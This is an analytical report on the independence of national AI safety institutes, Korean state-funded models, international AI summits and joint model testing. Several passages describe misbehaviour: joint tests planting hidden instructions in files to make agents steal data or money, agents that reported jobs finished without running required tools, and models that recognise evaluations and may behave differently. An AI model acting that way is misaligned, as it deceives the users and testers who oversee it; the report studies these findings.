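Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a hypothetical model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, or 6% of the threshold. The safety duties are therefore more likely, for now, to apply to the biggest American models than to Korean ones.

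The penalties are light. If a developer neglects these duties, the minister can order it to stop or correct the violation, and can fine it up to 30 million won (roughly £16,000) only if it disobeys. For a large developer, the order would matter much more than the fine. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

The Act has not given the institute a right of access to models before release, which Kim says it needs most. In November he said companies don't invite the institute in just because it wants to test something. He hopes to secure access through diplomacy and changes to the rules.

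### Paying for home-grown models

In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build Korean foundation models, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the AI business of the games company NC, and the start-up Upstage. The ministry planned to support them with computing power and data, and to eliminate teams in stages. 윤 (2026) values the programme at 530 billion won in *“전 국민 무료” 한국 정부가 내놓는 AI 서비스, 자세히 들여다봤더니*. The government also hopes to offer everyone in the country a free Korean chatbot by the end of 2026.

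The ministry eliminated two teams, NC AI and Naver, in January 2026. NC AI scored too low, and Naver's model fell short on originality because part of it relied on a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver is the country's leading internet company, so eliminating it showed that the ministry was willing to disappoint a powerful firm, at least over a requirement it cared about.

Motif Technologies, a start-up, then joined through an extra call for applicants, and the four remaining teams faced a second evaluation in August. The ministry commissioned Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, to run its usual benchmarks. Motif came first on these benchmarks by a wide margin, as 서 (2026) reported in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*. But it finished last overall, according to the totals in Lee Seung-hyun's ZDNet Korea column on the dispute that followed.

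| Team | Artificial Analysis index | Ministry's total, out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 | Continues |
| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 | Continues |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 | Continues |
| Motif Technologies | 47 | 65.8 | Out |

The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points. A benchmark run by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body, counted for another 15, scores from ten outside experts for 35, and scores from users for the last 25. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung acknowledged Motif's strong benchmark results but said its model had scored lower on usability, according to *독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다* (정, 2026).

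Motif objected to the evaluation. The ministry had at first published only the averages, the gaps between first and last place, and the top team and score in each category, saying it had to consider fairness and transparency as well as the effect on the companies. On 27 August, nine days after announcing the result, it released all four total scores without warning.

The three surviving teams will get more of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to 안's *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"* (2026). The ministry is due to choose two finalists at the end of 2026, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026).

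### Do safety results affect the funding?

Kim told ZDNet Korea that the institute had carried out the safety evaluation for the foundation model programme, and listed this among its achievements. But the findings do not seem to have counted towards the scores that decided who kept state support.

Safety was one of seven areas in NIA's benchmark for the August scoring, which also included mathematics, general knowledge and Korean (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). The published breakdown lists no role for the institute, though NIA may have consulted it. If the seven areas carried equal weight, safety was worth about 2.1 points out of 100.

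Losing all its safety points would not have eliminated LG AI Research, which finished third with 69.0 points. Even if that total included full marks for safety, it would have had 66.9 without them, still ahead of Motif. The expert reviewers also checked that each model met a minimum standard of originality, but the published criteria include no minimum for safety.

If the institute's findings don't decide who gets chips, companies have less reason to lobby it and the ministry has less reason to interfere. The drawback is that a team could do badly in the institute's tests and keep its funding.

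The ministry would also have reasons to keep a bad result quiet. It chose the teams and paid for their computing, and the government wants the public to use Korean AI. A report that a finalist's safeguards were weak would reflect badly on the ministry's judgement as well as the company's product. The state is itself the investor in South Korea, whereas a minister in Britain might worry that a damaging report would drive an investor away.

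Outside experts' suggestions for the next round mostly concern how the ministry measures performance. 서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, reports calls for a wider range of benchmarks and clearer targets for usability. Lee Seung-hyun, who teaches at Gachon University, said usability should be measured with reproducible figures, not a vote on impressions. None of the proposals in the article would make passing a safety test a condition of support.

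### Forty-two models and almost no scores

For its first year and a half, the institute published almost nothing about how models had performed. The main exception was Kanana, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao, which the institute had evaluated with the country's telecommunications standards association. In May 2026 it released a list of 42 Korean and foreign models it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026. The list named the models and the subjects of the tests but gave no detailed data, according to *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026).

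People in the industry thought the institute was reluctant to publish its test scores because they might expose a gap between the leading foreign models and Korean ones, including those in the ministry's own programme. They were guessing at its motives, and there is no evidence that anyone ordered it to stay silent. If they are right, the institute was protecting a national project from embarrassment.

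In June the institute published its first detailed report, on the study of data leaks by AI agents it had done with Singapore's institute. The study found that agents that were good at their tasks did not necessarily handle sensitive information safely. Some also reported jobs as finished without having run the required tools. The findings are useful, but the report identified the models only as A, B and C, so a business choosing between them could not tell which to avoid.

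Kim said that the institute would publish as much as possible from then on, unless the company refused. It might withhold a model's name if the company asked. This policy is a large improvement on publishing a list without scores, but it still lets a company block unfavorable results.

As in the United States, secrecy is easier to justify for unreleased models than for open ones. A company's veto is hardest to defend for models the government funds, because the ministry could require publication in return for its chips.

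### Agreements with foreign developers

South Korea also wants the big American developers to invest and to work with its institute. In October 2025 the science ministry signed a memorandum with OpenAI that included a search for data-centre sites outside the Seoul area. The same day, OpenAI and SK Telecom agreed to explore building a data centre. SK Telecom was already one of the five teams in the foundation model programme, so it now partners with both the government and a foreign rival.

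Three agreements in 2026 brought in the institute:

- In April, Google DeepMind signed a memorandum with the ministry, which the two sides are using to discuss safety frameworks and testing methods. ZDNet Korea reported that Google would also open its first AI campus in the world in South Korea.
- On 17 June, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the institute itself. 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*, describes it as extending the ministry's 2025 agreement to safety. The two will share methods for testing high-risk uses, and will use the institute's own Korean-language questions to look for false or unsafe answers.
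- On 18 June, Anthropic signed a memorandum with the ministry. The institute will work with the company on attacking AI agents to find their weaknesses and on the risk of misuse in Korean. They will also share information about cyber threats.

The Korean-language tests could be valuable because, as Kim pointed out, a model can give safer answers in one language than in another. American developers have good reason to want help testing in Korean, which the institute can offer in exchange for access.

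The exchange seems to have been limited so far. ZDNet Korea's account of the agreements mentions no right to test unreleased models, and five months after signing with OpenAI, Kim still called access to models a problem to solve. The companies gained official partners in a country where they want customers, and it isn't clear that they gave up control over what the institute sees.

Nothing suggests that the institute has been lenient with these companies in return for investment, but outsiders can hardly check because it has published so few results for named models. As in Japan, a critical report on an American model might even suit the government.

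### The "Geneva of the AI age"

The government hopes AI will bring it international standing as well as exports. It is bidding to host a "Global AI Hub", where United Nations agencies would use AI to work on problems such as climate change, disease, hunger and the plight of refugees. It signed a letter of intent with six UN bodies in March 2026, and senior figures from nine international organisations attended the plan's launch event in May. Five development banks have also shown interest, according to a column in 전자신문, *유엔 글로벌 AI 허브, 대한민국이 설계하는 'AI 시대의 제네바'* (2026), whose title compares the project to Geneva.

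Parliament provided 500 million won in April to choose a site for the "Global AI Hub". The ministry and NIA are leading the work, and local governments were expected to compete to host the hub, according to 박's *'글로벌 AI 허브' 입지 선정 시동…전국 지자체 유치 경쟁 본격화* (2026). In October, South Korea's ambassador to the UN became co-chair of the UN's global dialogue on AI governance, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026).

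That month, a panel organised by the newspaper Electronic Times argued that South Korea should use "moral leadership" in AI safety to win business abroad. The panel saw safety as a way for Korean companies to stand out, as well as a matter of following rules (정, 2026, *한국, AI '모럴 리더십' 잡아야”…안전·신뢰를 수출 경쟁력으로*).

The hub's stated purpose is to apply AI to the UN's work, so it would not directly help the institute test models. But hosting it could put useful pressure on the government, because foreign buyers and UN agencies would have good reason to ask how Korean models had performed in the institute's safety tests. Under the institute's present policy, a company could stop it from answering.

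## The summits: from safety talks to investment announcements

Governments held four international AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. The first dealt with the dangers of advanced models. At the fourth, the host country's ministers added up pledges for data centres. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva, and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

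| Summit | Who took part | Safety commitments | Investment at or around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, the EU, and heads of AI companies | A declaration on frontier risks; government testing of new models; an international scientific report | No package at the summit; Microsoft pledged £2.5 billion to Britain four weeks later |
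| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU, online; ministers from a larger group, in person | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks; governments agreed to link their institutes | Nothing comparable to the later summits |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | More than 1,000 people from about 100 countries; India co-chaired | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the US and Britain did not sign | €109 billion for France; a separate €200 billion EU plan |
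| India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Leaders including Narendra Modi and Brazil's President Lula; heads of AI companies | A declaration backed by 86 countries; company promises on testing in more languages | Over $250 billion for infrastructure, by the Indian government's count |
| Geneva AI Summit, 21–22 June 2027 | Planned: governments, companies, universities and campaign groups | Not yet agreed | None yet |

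The investment totals are hard to compare. They cover different periods and mix firm plans with hopes.

### Inside France's €109 billion

President Emmanuel Macron announced the French total on 9 February 2025, the evening before the Paris summit. He compared it with Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that Donald Trump had presented less than three weeks earlier. To attract investors, he said France had plenty of nuclear electricity to run their computers.

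Five investors accounted for most of the money:

| Investor | Pledge | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | €30–50 billion | A very large AI data-centre campus |
| Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm | €20 billion | Data centres and related infrastructure |
| Fluidstack, a computing company | €10 billion | A supercomputer |
| Amazon | €6 billion | Cloud computing |
| Iliad, a French telecoms group | €3 billion | Data centres and AI |

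These pledges add up to between €69 billion and €89 billion. The uncertainty about the Emirati contribution alone equals 18% of the €109 billion.

The Emirati agreement was new, since the two governments had signed it only days earlier. Most of Iliad's €3 billion pledge came from a €2.5 billion expansion that its data-centre business had announced with another investor two months before, in December 2024. Brookfield already owned a French data-centre company that was expanding, so some of its €20 billion might have come anyway. The summit probably sped up some decisions and gave investors a reason to announce others together, but nobody has separated those effects.

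Large projects take years to build after they are announced. In May 2025 the Emirati investor MGX, the French state bank Bpifrance, the French developer Mistral and the chipmaker Nvidia set out plans for a campus south-east of Paris. They expected to start building in the second half of 2026 and to open the first part in 2028. Even on schedule, the campus, which is the largest item in Macron's total, would have no working computers by the end of 2026. Smaller projects can move faster. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million to equip a data centre south of Paris.

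France set up a safety institute, INESIA, nine days before Macron's announcement. INESIA is a partnership of existing public bodies and has no legal status of its own. The directorate that promotes French business helps run it. If INESIA found a serious fault in a Mistral model, it would be criticising a company that is building a national project with a state bank. There is no sign that these ties have influenced its work.

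### India's pledges

Two Indian conglomerates accounted for most of the New Delhi total. Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years, and Adani promised $100 billion by 2035. Spread evenly over those periods, the combined $210 billion comes to about $26 billion a year.

Some of the investment plans predated the summit. Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, with Adani as a partner, in October 2025 and presented it again at the summit. Adding Google's plans to Adani's may count some of the same buildings twice. Microsoft and Amazon also announced large investments in India two months before the summit.

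It is too early to judge how much of the pledged investment India will receive. The pledges depend mostly on domestic companies, which would have had good reason to build data centres in a country of 1.4 billion people even without a summit. The summit gave the government an occasion to present these plans as a national achievement, with foreign leaders in the audience.

### Did companies keep the Seoul promise?

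The most specific safety commitment from any of the summits came from Seoul. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Naver and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to:

1. assess the severe risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, during training;
2. set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable;
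3. explain how it would keep risks below them, and not develop or release a model if it couldn't;
4. publish a framework covering all this by the Paris summit.

The deadline had some effect. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published frameworks in the weeks around the Paris summit. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and finished it in August. METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories by the end of 2025.

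The companies chose the thresholds in their own frameworks, and nobody had the job of checking whether they followed them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing detailed safety information about it. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and there was no summit body to settle the dispute.

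The French organisers could have used the Paris summit to assess the frameworks one by one, but they published no such assessment. A government seeking Amazon's investment may be reluctant to grade Amazon's safety policy in the same week. The omission could also be explained by the summit's much wider agenda, which France had set well before the investors signed up.

The Hiroshima process was a similar attempt to hold companies to voluntary promises. Japan began it in 2023 while chairing the G7 group of rich democracies, whose members agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, launched a questionnaire asking companies how they applied the code. About 20 organisations answered in the first round, and the OECD published their answers online. Like the Seoul frameworks, the answers are companies'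 descriptions of their own work. But the OECD is a standing organisation that asks everyone the same questions, so the process doesn't depend on the interests of the next summit host.

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. This is one promise from the summit that has held up well, with new editions published shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits. The report gave governments evidence, but they had no obligation to act on it.

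### Why the agenda changed

The hosts' interests explain part of the shift, because each host wrote an agenda that made its own strengths look important. Britain had a new institute to promote and wanted to lead on safety. France had Mistral, spare electricity and a president who had spent years courting foreign investors. India had a huge market and wanted to speak for poorer countries.

Hosting isn't the whole explanation, however, because Britain changed its position when it wasn't hosting. Its government had published a plan for AI growth by the Paris summit, and three days after the summit ended, ministers took "safety" out of their institute's name.

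The change of government in Washington also gave hosts that wanted American companies' money and the American government's signature less reason to push for strict commitments. Three weeks after Trump returned to office, his vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned European governments against excessive regulation. A year later in New Delhi, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

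But the agenda had begun to widen before Trump returned to office. The Seoul summit in May 2024 included innovation and inclusivity as priorities alongside safety, and France chose the word "Action" for its summit well before he took office.

Poorer countries had their own reasons for wanting the summits to cover more than safety. Many have few computers able to run advanced AI and little say over how companies design it, so being left out seems a more immediate risk than losing control of AI. India organised its summit around seven themes, including safe and trusted AI, access to computing, inclusion and economic growth. This broader agenda had a purpose beyond attracting investors, because a model that is safe only in English does little for a farmer who speaks Telugu.

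The broader agenda attracted more countries. La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) links to a report that 86 countries backed a call in New Delhi for safe, reliable and robust AI, about three times as many as signed at Bletchley. This time the United States and Britain joined. But a text that so many governments can accept probably places few demands on companies.

### How the institutes test together

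While the summits moved away from safety, the institutes continued technical work in their own network, which first met in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China and India are not members.

The network has published three joint tests. The first, a pilot led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1. The second, in February 2025, included safety tests in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports those tests in full. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents.

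Singapore led one half of the third exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how it worked. The institutes assembled 158 tasks in English, divided equally between the two risks, and translated them into eight other languages. They gave each task to two models, along with simulated tools such as email or file search. The tasks came in three types:

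- A user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed if it refused.
- A user asked for something harmless, but a file the agent opened contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The agent had to ignore the instruction and still do the original job.
- A harmless request left out something important, such as which of two people with the same name should receive a document. The agent could pass by asking.

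Two other models then judged the agents' work, and people who spoke the language checked the judgements. The testers recorded how often each agent passed and how often the automated judges disagreed with the humans.

Britain led the other half, on cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

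*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says the main focus of the exercise was better testing methods, "not ranking models". Seah and colleagues identify the models in the fraud and leaks tests only as A, B, C and D. That is a sensible way to start, but it gives developers little reason to worry about the results.

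*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published records of all three exercises to trace what each institute did. In every exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but the records show that Singapore ran them. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented role in running a model in any of the three, so wealth alone doesn't explain the division of labour. The United States skipped the third exercise.

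The automated judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part to check the Telugu and Hindi scores. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of labour caused the errors, but the people best placed to notice them had the least control over the scoring.

### A new name and a common method

Members confirmed the network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain became its coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety", as MLex noted in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). It fits the network's work, which is mostly improving methods, but "measurement" also suits governments that no longer want to be seen holding companies back.

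CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and invited industry representatives. NIST wrote that the early consensus among the network's members reflected many of CAISI's efforts. In describing CAISI's work with the network, NIST also mentioned promoting innovation, reflecting "American values" and countering authoritarian influence. A method shared by all members can therefore support one member's trade policy as well as their joint scientific work.

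The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed its first guide to best practice, which draws heavily on a draft by NIST. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to decide what they are measuring before they start, score every model by the same criteria, check automated marking against human judgement and try to get the best performance out of each model.

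The guide covers only automated tests that someone else has already designed. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and the interpretation of results.

The British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that members will next look for best practices on common problems, especially with agents. It also describes an article by Canada's institute that argues for publishing as much as possible about evaluations, except details that could help someone misuse a model or let developers train for the test. That advice is more directly relevant to independence than the guide is, but members are free to ignore it.

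Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after July 2025. Since then, the network's public output has been mostly written guidance.

### Do common methods weaken a host's influence?

Common testing methods help most when someone might tamper with the results. If Britain reported that a model had failed 5% of a standard set of attacks, and France and Japan ran the same attacks and got 30%, British officials would have to explain the difference. Knowing this in advance could discourage a minister from seeking a lower failure rate.

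However, a shared scoring method can't reveal a finding that an institute leaves out. To catch such omissions, other institutes need to test the same model and report on it themselves.

Suppose again that an institute that hides a weakness has a 5% chance of being found out, and that each of *n* other institutes has a 10% chance of finding the weakness and publishing it, independently of the rest. The chance of exposure is then

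1 − 0.95 × 0.9ⁿ.

It is about 15% with one other institute and 44% with five. Judging by these numbers, which are invented, a network probably needs several members that have their own access and are willing to publish before it changes a host's calculations much.

Britain and the United States have the most extensive access to unreleased frontier models, and the American institute stopped publishing its evaluations in June 2026. The other institutes mostly have to wait for the public version. It is also generous to assume that the institutes are independent. If they all depend on the same developer's goodwill, or their governments all want its data centres, they may all stay quiet.

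So the network protects the quality of tests better than it protects the decision to publish the results. Adan and colleagues recommend that every member of a joint test get direct access to the models and lead part of the work, with the right to publish. That would address the problem, but developers would have to agree to it.

### Geneva, the G20 and the Manchester Compact

The Swiss government has given the Geneva summit the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from Switzerland's communications office, names two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress, and making sure people use it safely. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the CERN physics laboratory, will help shape the programme. Switzerland also wants to discuss how developing countries can take part in AI, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

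Switzerland expects to gain from hosting. BAKOM says a summit would strengthen the country's position as a "dynamic research and innovation hub". Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025) repeats that aim on a website for foreign investors and Swiss exporters. The industry association digitalswitzerland hopes, in *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva*, that its national AI action plan will help shape the agenda and make Switzerland "a trustworthy hub for AI investments".

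The summit is expected to cost close to six million francs. La Télé reports that sponsorship and other contributions must have no influence on it. That is a good rule, but the larger risk is that a government hoping for investment from companies may soften the agenda even if those companies contribute nothing to the summit. This concern will be greater in 2028, because the host will be the United Arab Emirates, the largest investor in Macron's package.

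Britain is using a different forum to bring safety back. It takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact". In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he proposes four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
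- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

UK AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. In April 2026 the technology secretary had already told Reuters that many governments wanted to learn from the institute after it evaluated Anthropic's Mythos.

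The Manchester Compact is so far a proposal, not a treaty or convention, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham wants a deal in 2027. The G20 works by consensus, so one large member can block a deal. Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" at the United Nations in September, hours after Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on this but needs the support of both the United States and China.

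Britain has been more cautious about other countries' proposals. By late September it had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI and for mandatory measures before release (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). Ministers may have objected to the word "mandatory" or preferred to lead their own initiative.

Burnham's plan shows that a host can want prestige and still put safety first. British officials gain standing if other countries adopt standards their institute wrote, and those standards would be worth little if people thought they were lax. The third guardrail will be harder to negotiate. The proposal doesn't say who would choose the independent experts, whether developers would have to let them in, or whether they could publish what they found.

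## What the five countries have in common and where they differ

All five institutes test AI with the consent of the companies that make it. None of them can order a company to hand over a model, and none can stop a release. (The US government did force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but it used export controls, and CAISI has no such power.)

The five governments want different things from the AI industry. Britain wants foreign developers to invest, and the United States wants to sell American AI abroad. Japan mainly wants its people and companies to use AI. Singapore wants that too, along with a testing industry, and South Korea wants its own developers to catch up with the leaders.

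| | United Kingdom | United States | Japan | Singapore | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Study and test for security risks; ministers can change it | Test models, assess foreign rivals, resist foreign rules; the commerce secretary can change it | Write guides and help with standards; a draft would add growth | Research and testing; the partner agency both promotes and regulates industry | Research and testing, under a ministry that funds and polices AI |
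| Access | Voluntary; most leading Western models before release | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Plans to test new products from companies that sign up | Voluntary; pre-release access unclear | Voluntary; tests state-backed models; pre-release access to foreign ones unclear |
| Money | £66 million a year | $10 million a year | ¥8.8 billion for fiscal 2026, from a supplementary budget | About US$7.4 million a year for the whole host centre; AI share unclear | 8.9 billion won in 2026 |
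| People | Over 100 technical staff, some from AI companies | No permanent director; current staff number unclear | About 30 in March 2026, some on loan | Staff number unclear | Seven in the evaluation office |
| Publication | Some results for named models | Reports halted in June 2026 | Guides and tools, no model results | General lessons; companies keep their results | Few scores; companies can refuse |

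The most important missing information is in the testing agreements. Public documents don't make clear who has the final say over publication in Britain or the United States. It is also unclear in all five countries how many testers later take jobs at companies whose models they tested.

### What would show that economic hopes change findings

If economic hopes made an institute lenient, it should be most lenient with the companies its government most wants to please. Those would be foreign developers that might invest in Britain, and domestic developers in the United States and South Korea. An institute that was equally lenient with every company might instead be short of staff or afraid of losing access.

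Leniency could take several forms:

- **A softened or delayed report.** The published version would differ from the testers' draft, or the date would slip after a minister or company asked. Outsiders would probably need leaked documents or a whistleblower to prove it.
- **A dropped line of research.** Staff would stop studying a risk that embarrassed an investor, without a good technical reason.
- **A weaker test for a favoured company.** Testers would spend fewer hours attacking its model, or mark its answers more kindly.

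Outsiders can sometimes check whether one institute's test is weaker by comparing two institutes' results for the same model. The AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another open model, GLM-5.2, did about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The American estimate puts the Chinese model further behind, as one would expect if trade aims had influenced it, but gross distortion looks unlikely because the difference is small and CAISI's figure also covered subjects such as mathematics and science.

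No similar comparison is possible for the safeguards of the latest American models, because CAISI isn't publishing its results.

### How strong is the evidence?

The strongest evidence would be documents or testimony showing that an institute altered, delayed or dropped a result for an economic reason. A minister's change to an institute's mandate is weaker evidence, because it may not have affected any result. A conflict of interest is weaker still, because it gives someone a reason to be lenient but doesn't show that they were.

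| Country | What happened | Grade | Was the motive economic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Ministers dropped bias from the institute's focus | Changed mandate | Possibly, but politics explains more |
| UK | The government combined testing and investment in company agreements | Conflict of interest | Yes |
| US | The commerce secretary told CAISI to resist foreign rules | Changed mandate | Yes, openly |
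| US | The administration halted CAISI's reports | Changed mandate, in effect | Doubtful; security explains more |
| Japan | The host agency gained the power to invest in AI | Conflict of interest | Yes |
| Japan | Officials drafted a mission that includes industrial competitiveness | Proposed change of mandate | Yes |
| Singapore | AI sellers help to steer the public testing tools | Conflict of interest | Yes |
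| South Korea | The ministry funds models that its institute tests | Conflict of interest | Yes |
| South Korea | The institute released almost no scores for its first year and a half | Conflict of interest | Suspected, not shown |

None of these is a proven case of someone changing a finding. The halt to CAISI's reports comes closest, since it kept results from the public, but there is no evidence that anyone altered them. Critics quoted by ABC News were worried about what the White House might do to future findings.

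There is also some evidence that the institutes act independently. UK AISI has found serious weaknesses in models from companies that had signed agreements with the government, and CAISI reported that DeepSeek's model was often cheaper than its American rival.

The lack of a proven case is stronger evidence against lies than against omissions. The data-centre example used invented chances of discovery, 50% for false praise and 5% for an omission. At those rates, if institutes had published ten false reports, the chance that none had been caught would be 0.5¹⁰, about 0.1%. If they had left out ten weaknesses, the chance would be 0.95¹⁰, about 60%.

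This assumes that catching one case doesn't make the next easier to catch. Even so, institutes could have left out quite a few embarrassing findings without anyone outside knowing.

### Other explanations for weak oversight

None of the five institutes has the legal power to demand a model, which is the obvious explanation for their dependence on companies. ABC News contrasts AI testing with American car safety, where a government agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. All five institutes lack legal power, so this can't explain why Britain publishes results for named models and South Korea mostly doesn't.

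This explanation also partly overlaps with the economic one, because a government may avoid legislating in order to attract companies. TLT (2026), a British law firm, wrote that the UK government remained committed to making the country a global hub for AI investment while relying on UK AISI's early access to models. But governments may also avoid legislating for other reasons, including the fear of writing a bad law.

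In November 2025, Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* called Britain's institute the only well-resourced one. CAISI and South Korea's institute have a small fraction of its budget. A small team may run shallow tests simply because it has no time for better ones. But governments set these budgets, and a government that spends heavily on building AI and very little on testing it shows its economic priorities.

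Security concerns explain some of the secrecy around testing. Some findings would be dangerous to publish, and governments want to see powerful models before foreigners do. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that Trump's executive order strengthened the state's claim to assess a model before anyone else. Security concerns account well for the White House's request to delay British testing, but not for Singapore's rules, which keep test results private even for ordinary business software.

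Trump's return to office explains CAISI's new mandate better than any change in what companies wanted. InternetUA (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, cites a Washington Post report that officials pushed out Collin Burns, CAISI's director for less than a week in April, because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. If that is right, the government removed a director for being too close to a company, which is the opposite of what the capture theory predicts. His removal would also show that politicians can damage an institute's independence while reducing a company's influence.

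Developers know more about a model than testers do because they trained it and saw how it behaved along the way. Testers have to find out for themselves, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites research in which frontier models detected evaluations with up to 80% accuracy. So a strict, well-funded institute could still miss a serious danger, and outsiders might mistake its failure for leniency.

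### Which explanation fits each country?

In Britain, the lack of legal power best explains how the institute lost access to models in September 2026. Two months earlier, a committee of MPs had warned that the country "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to advanced AI, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Britain's economic hopes may have helped delay a law, but they don't explain why the White House intervened.

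In the United States, the change of government explains most of CAISI's new mandate, and security concerns best explain why the reports stopped. Trade aims explain some of what CAISI chose to study. A larger budget would help it test more models but wouldn't let it publish against the White House's wishes.

Japan's institute mainly lacked staff and money, which explains why it could not evaluate models itself in April 2026. If its planned expansion gives it 100 staff and a proper testing environment by fiscal 2028 but it still publishes nothing critical, a lack of resources will be a much weaker excuse.

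Economic aims explain the most in Singapore, where the government designed testing largely as a service to business. Singapore never set up a public body to judge companies strictly, so its economic aims haven't really eroded one.

South Korea is the hardest case to explain. Its evaluation office had only seven people, which explains why testing was limited but not why the institute withheld scores it already had. Companies' objections, caution about a new method and the ministry's stake in Korean models could each have contributed, but the public record doesn't show which mattered most.

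### What five cases cannot settle

There are six explanations, counting the economic one, and only five countries. Several explanations apply to each country, so even a perfect description of all five wouldn't let us distinguish between the explanations.

All five governments also want to gain from AI. A comparison with a country that has a capable institute and little interest in AI investment would help test whether wanting to gain from AI weakens an institute, but none of the five is such a country. The five differ in many other ways, including size, laws and whether they have leading developers of their own.

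Comparing companies within one country might reveal more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed their agreements with Britain at different times in 2025, so a researcher could count how often UK AISI published weaknesses in each company's safeguards before and after that company signed. The researcher could then compare the change with the record for companies that hadn't yet signed. If published criticism fell after each signing while private criticism stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that UK AISI had softened its public reports.

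The researcher would need the institute's private findings, because a fall in published criticism might only mean that the company had improved its safeguards. There are also few published reports on named models, so one unusual model could change the result.

Relying on public evidence also makes the more open institutes look worse than they are. Britain publishes enough for critics to argue about its choices. An institute that publishes almost nothing gives them much less to criticise, even if it is less independent.

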